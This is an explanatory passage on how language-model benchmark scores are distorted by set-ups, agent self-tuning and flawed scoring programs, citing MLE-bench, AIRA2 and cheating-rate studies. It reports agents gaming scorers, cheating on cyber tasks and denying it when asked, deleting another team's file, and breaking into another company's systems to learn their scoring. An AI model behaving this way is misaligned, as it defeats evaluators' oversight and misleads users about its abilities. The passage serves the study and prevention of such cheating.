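A language model's score also depends on its set-up: its instructions, the tools it can use, the number of attempts allowed, and the program that passes information between the model and the test. Suppose a model scores 70% on a reasoning test with the standard set-up and 100% with a set-up adapted to it. A table that listed the 100% beside a rival's standard score of 80% would show the rival 20 points behind, although the rival is 10 points ahead when both use the standard set-up.

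A standard set-up can also be unfair. It may require a format that only some models have been trained on, or remove information that a model normally keeps. So the 70% in this example might understate what the model can do in a well-designed product. The adapted score reasonably measures what the best available system can achieve. To compare models, evaluators should use one set-up for all of them or give every developer the same chance to adapt it.

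How the developer arrived at the adaptation also matters. Designing it on practice tasks and then running the test once is legitimate, but trying 50 set-ups on the test and reporting the best is test-set tuning. A set-up that contains hints about particular test tasks is worse, because its designer has done part of the work that the test is supposed to measure. Users should also have access to the adapted set-up, because they cannot get the advertised performance without it. By the same reasoning, using a different model for each benchmark, as LeCun described, is misleading unless the developer says so, because no single model achieves all the scores.

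Developers often publish too little for readers to judge any of this. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) discusses coding scores from September 2026 that seemed to put Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 ahead of GPT-6, with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 far behind. The developers had said very little about the prompts, tools and methods they used, so the scores might not have been comparable.

Arena handles some of these differences by listing set-ups separately. Its coding leaderboard labels certain OpenAI entries "codex-harness" to show that these models ran in a special set-up. The rules of April 2026 also let a provider choose the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a visitor's question. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a version of the policy that also covers the agent mode Arena has since introduced, does not include that permission. A provider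 could use a system prompt to make answers more appealing to voters, so the prompt should at least be the same one that customers get.

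## AI agents as entrants: automated tuning and exploited scoring programs

Language models can also build competition entries. A model working as an agent writes and runs programs, reads the results and decides what to try next without a person's help. It can try far more versions than a person would, so it may overfit whatever score it is given. It may also find a flaw in the scoring program and raise its score without doing the task. Fresh test cases expose overfitting, but a flawed scoring program will usually accept the same trick on new cases.

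### How agents search for a solution

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 75 past Kaggle competitions. An agent gets the task description, the data and up to 24 hours on a machine with one graphics processor. It earns a medal if its submission would have ranked high enough among the human entries on the private leaderboard, for example in the top 10% of a contest with at least 1,000 teams. Chan and colleagues avoided the public leaderboards because some human entries had overfitted to them.

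Unlike a human team on Kaggle, the agent never sees a test score. It can check as often as it likes whether its submission file is valid, but the checking tool does not show how good the predictions are. The agent therefore has to hold back some training data as a validation set. AIDE, the most successful of the three agent programs in the original tests, works roughly like this:

1. A language model writes a complete solution, which AIDE runs and scores on validation data.
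2. AIDE picks an earlier solution and asks the model to repair or improve it.
3. It runs the new version and records the score.
4. It repeats this until it has used up 24 hours or produced 500 versions, then submits the best scorer.

Selection bias grows slowly with the number of versions. In the earlier example with independent errors, going from 50 versions to 500 raises it only from 2.8 points to about 3.8.

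A misleading score does more damage in a search, because later solutions build on the one that earned it. AIRA2, an agent from Meta, keeps a population of solutions and picks parents for new ones by their rank. With its published settings and a population of ten, the top-ranked solution has a 45% chance of being the next parent and the second has a 27% chance. If the top solution ranked first by luck, the agent spends much of its time improving the wrong one.

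Agents have improved quickly on this benchmark. The best agent in 2024 won a medal in 16.9% of competitions. In 2026, CobraAgent won a medal in 78.9% within 24 hours, although on a subset of 30 competitions.

The 2024 figure rises to 34.1% if a competition counts as a success when any of eight attempts wins a medal. To achieve this rate, an entrant would need the test answers to know which attempt to submit. The benchmark's code page, *mle bench*, recommends running each evaluation at least three times and reporting the average with its standard error.

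Developers can also overfit the agent. They run the grading program on their own machines, so they could keep any change that helps the agent win more medals on the 75 competitions. Chan and colleagues supply seven further competitions for development, but using them is optional.

### The gap between validation and test scores

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) found that choosing an agent's final solution by test score instead of validation score would have raised its medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. This gap overstates what agents lose by relying on validation scores, because choosing by test score is itself test-set tuning.

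Many of the same researchers then looked for the cause of the gap. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, compared two ways of scoring an agent's attempts on the 30-competition subset, with three runs per competition for the full system. In the first, agents chose their own validation splits and reported their own scores. In the second, the researchers divided the labelled data once and kept the same split throughout:

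- 80% went to the agent for training.
- 10% supplied the scores that guided the search. The agent saw the scores but not the labels.
- 10% stayed out of the search and decided which solution to submit.

A separate container calculated the scores. The table shows the average percentile on the human leaderboards, where 100 is first place.

| Running time | Agents score themselves | Fixed, hidden evaluation |
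|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 43.4 | 59.9 |
| 24 hours | 56.8 | 71.8 |
| 72 hours | 56.3 | 76.0 |

Agents that scored themselves did not improve between 24 and 72 hours, while those given the fixed evaluation did. The table implies that the fixed evaluation raised scores by 15.0 points at 24 hours and 19.7 at 72, although the paper's text gives 13.0 and 18.4. Each average has a standard error of about 4 points, so the size of the benefit is uncertain with either set of figures.

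With the fixed evaluation, choosing the solution by test score would have added only about 4 points. Results were also similar whether the final choice used the 10% that had guided the search or the 10% kept out of it. If the agent had overfitted to the search data, choosing with the untouched data should have given noticeably better solutions. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation caused the "overfitting" reported earlier. For instance, one solution might get an easy validation split, and another might have a bug that gives it a perfect score.

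This is partly a matter of terminology. Picking a solution because its split was easy is selection bias, even if the agent never adapted to particular cases. Scoring every solution on the same cases reduces this bias because the errors in their scores become correlated. The experiment also changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the fixed split and how much from taking the scoring away from the agent.

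Bertran and colleagues also found no visible overfitting in their experiments with Claude agents when the agents saw only scores from hidden validation data. Some runs lasted several hundred attempts, and validation scores stayed close to scores on separate data the agents never saw. Most tasks had at least 5,000 validation cases, so this is weaker evidence about contests with a few hundred.

The result changed when Bertran and colleagues let agents read the validation data and told them to "maximize validation accuracy at all costs". They also made some validation sets smaller or added wrong labels, which rewarded memorisation. Of 102 solutions that had each set a new best validation score, 38 did more than 10% better on the validation data than on unseen data. The agents had often trained on the validation cases.

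Bertran and colleagues then tested a way to detect this. One agent summarised each solution in at most 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is enough to describe a good general method but not the details of thousands of validation cases. A fresh agent received only that summary and the training data, and tried to match the original's validation score. It failed on all 38 overfitted solutions and on 6 of the other 64. An organiser could try this on finalists, though the test has only been shown to catch large gaps, and each attempt requires rebuilding the system.

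A gap between validation and test scores can have causes other than overfitting. *FML-bench* (2026) defines a signed gap as the improvement on validation data minus the improvement on test data, and treats a positive value as overfitting. But the gap would also be positive if improvements were harder to achieve on the test set. The benchmark's main results use the absolute gap, which chance alone makes positive on average, so it cannot show that agents overfit without a comparison to the gap expected from noise.

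*MLS-Bench* (2026) checks for overfitting more directly by also scoring agents' methods on an unfamiliar kind of data. For most models, the gap between scores on familiar and unfamiliar data shrank from the first submission to the last, so repeated refinement had mostly produced improvements that carried over.

### Raising the score without doing the task

*MLS-Bench* also illustrates the second problem. Agents must devise a better method for each task, but without a size limit an agent could raise its score by submitting a larger model. That model might be more accurate even on fresh data, so nobody could tell from the score that the agent had invented nothing.

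Researchers use the term reward hacking for cases where an agent satisfies a task's checks in a way that defeats the task's purpose. The security company Gray Swan began publishing its own measurements in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

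The tracker counted three kinds of behaviour as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a large file that another team was still using. This was bad behaviour, but it didn't exploit a scoring program. The tracker's rates are therefore only a rough guide to how often an agent would exploit a competition's scorer.

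The order of the best models is also uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 has a rate of 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large for such uncertainty to explain. Gray Swan keeps its test items private and pays for the public tests itself, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Measured rates of cheating depend heavily on the task and on how hard evaluators look. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, built a system to search its old evaluation records for agents that had used their tools to cheat. One category was "solution contamination", in which an agent solves a task with information it was not meant to have. The system found cheating in 0.3% of the records from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. People checked each case of successful cheating, but NIST, CAISI's parent agency, warns that the system may have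 missed others.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. With the ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5% of the tasks, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Excluding the passes that involved cheating, the success rate was 26.1%.

The strictest instructions against cheating, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Four models did worse with a warning than without one, though this could be chance, since each model had only 23 runs per set of instructions. The type of cheating also changed, with fewer web searches and more probing of the evaluation system.

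Asking an agent whether it cheated is unreliable too. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found that all five leading models it tested on cyber tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. The evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI evaluation the previous month had broken into another company's systems, apparently to learn how they were being scored.

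Cheating can also spread between agents that share their work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's submission. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. Many competition agents pool their solutions, as AIRA2 does, so a team that catches an exploit should delete it from the shared record instead of just marking it as a failure.

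### How organisers respond

The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge encourages entrants to use language models as much as they like. AIcrowd describes the contest as partly a test of how far agents can get by repeatedly improving a clear score. A ban would be hard to enforce, since reviewers often cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote a piece of code.

AIcrowd also warns that entrants can manipulate its operation counter, flopscope, in ways that would be "very unambiguously hacking once pointed out". One example is changing the counts it holds in memory. Entrants are responsible for this even if a language model wrote the code. The re-run on fresh networks would not expose the tampering, because the counter would give a false total there too.

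**Isolated scoring** mainly addresses exploitation. AIcrowd runs entries without network access and disqualifies any that try to read the private random seeds or the grader's internal data. But cutting off the network does not protect a counter that shares memory with the entry. The AIRA2 design is safer in this respect because agents submit a solution to a separate container and get back only a score. An agent can still overfit by tuning to the scores it receives.

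**Limits on trials** address overfitting to the organiser's data. AIcrowd counts all team members' submissions against a shared allowance. Such limits matter more when agents compete, because an agent can easily use all 610 submissions that the Phase 2 rules allow, while few people would have the patience. MLE-bench goes further and gives no test scores at all. Neither rule stops an exploit, which needs only one submission, or limits how often an agent checks its own validation set.

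Fresh final tests keep overfitting from raising the final score. They also expose exploits that rely on stored answers to particular cases, but not exploits that work on any case. To catch the second kind, an organiser could re-score finalists with another, independently written scoring program. A real solution should score nearly the same on both programs, while an exploit that depends on a flaw in the first should fail on the other.

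Organisers can also look for exploits directly. Chan and colleagues had a language model search agents' logs for forbidden behaviour, such as writing predictions from memory instead of training a model. They also compared each agent's code with 50 leading public solutions to the same competition and disqualified any code more than 60% similar to one of them. The log search works for MLE-bench because the evaluators run the agents and keep the logs. In an ordinary competition, entrants run agents on their own machines, so the organiser sees only the finished code unless the rules require the logs.

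Another method is to plant a loophole and record which agents use it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this in a benchmark of command-line and coding tasks, so that a program can identify cheating without human reviewers or another language model's judgement. The method gives clear evidence against agents that use the planted loophole, but it can miss agents that ignore it and find a flaw the organisers do not know about.
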